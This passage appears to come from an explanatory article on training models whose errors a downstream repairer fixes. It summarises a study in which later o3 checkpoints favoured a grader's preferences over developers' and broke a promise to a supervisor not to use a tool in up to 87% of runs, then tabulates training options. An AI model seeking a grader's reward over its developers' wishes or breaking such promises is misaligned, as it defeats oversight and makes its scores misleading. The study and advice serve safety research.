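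A model may also learn to try to pass a check for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run without safety training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers, so ordinary scores can't distinguish them.

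The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader preferred one coding style and the developers or users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the copies behaved differently, the researchers could tell whose preference the model followed. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

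In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although the tool would help it finish the task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

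The trend was strong in two of the four main coding tests but weaker and mixed in the other two. The training run did not involve silent repair, and the study did not test whether holding back a check solves the problem. The study does support the general concern that a model can become more responsive to whatever scores it, which makes high scores from that source weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

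A developer can reduce this risk by reserving at least one check for evaluation, such as expert grades on a random sample of original answers. New questions graded by the same reviewer are not enough, because the reviewer would miss the same kinds of errors. The reserved check also becomes less independent if the team repeatedly uses it to choose between trained versions.

### Choosing by situation

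Whether to train the upstream model on its repaired errors depends on how long the repairer will stay in place, how reliable its verdicts are, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the upstream model.

| Situation | What the arguments favour |
|---|---|
| Temporary repairer, reliable verdicts | Train on first-pass scores, and on corrections that a separate check confirms |
| Temporary repairer, unreliable verdicts | Grade original outputs by other means before training, and use the verdicts only to find cases worth examining |
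| Permanent repairer, reliable verdicts, cheap repairs | Train on the final result, and show repaired errors to engineers and evaluators |
| Permanent repairer, reliable verdicts, costly repairs | Add a small first-pass reward or a penalty that matches the cost of a repair |
| Permanent repairer, unreliable verdicts | Improve the repairer first, and keep its verdicts out of upstream training |
| Shared blind spots | Get labels from tests, outside evidence or people, because the repairer misses the same errors |
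| Independent blind spots | Use the repairer's verdicts as labels if they are reliable, and reserve a different check for evaluation |
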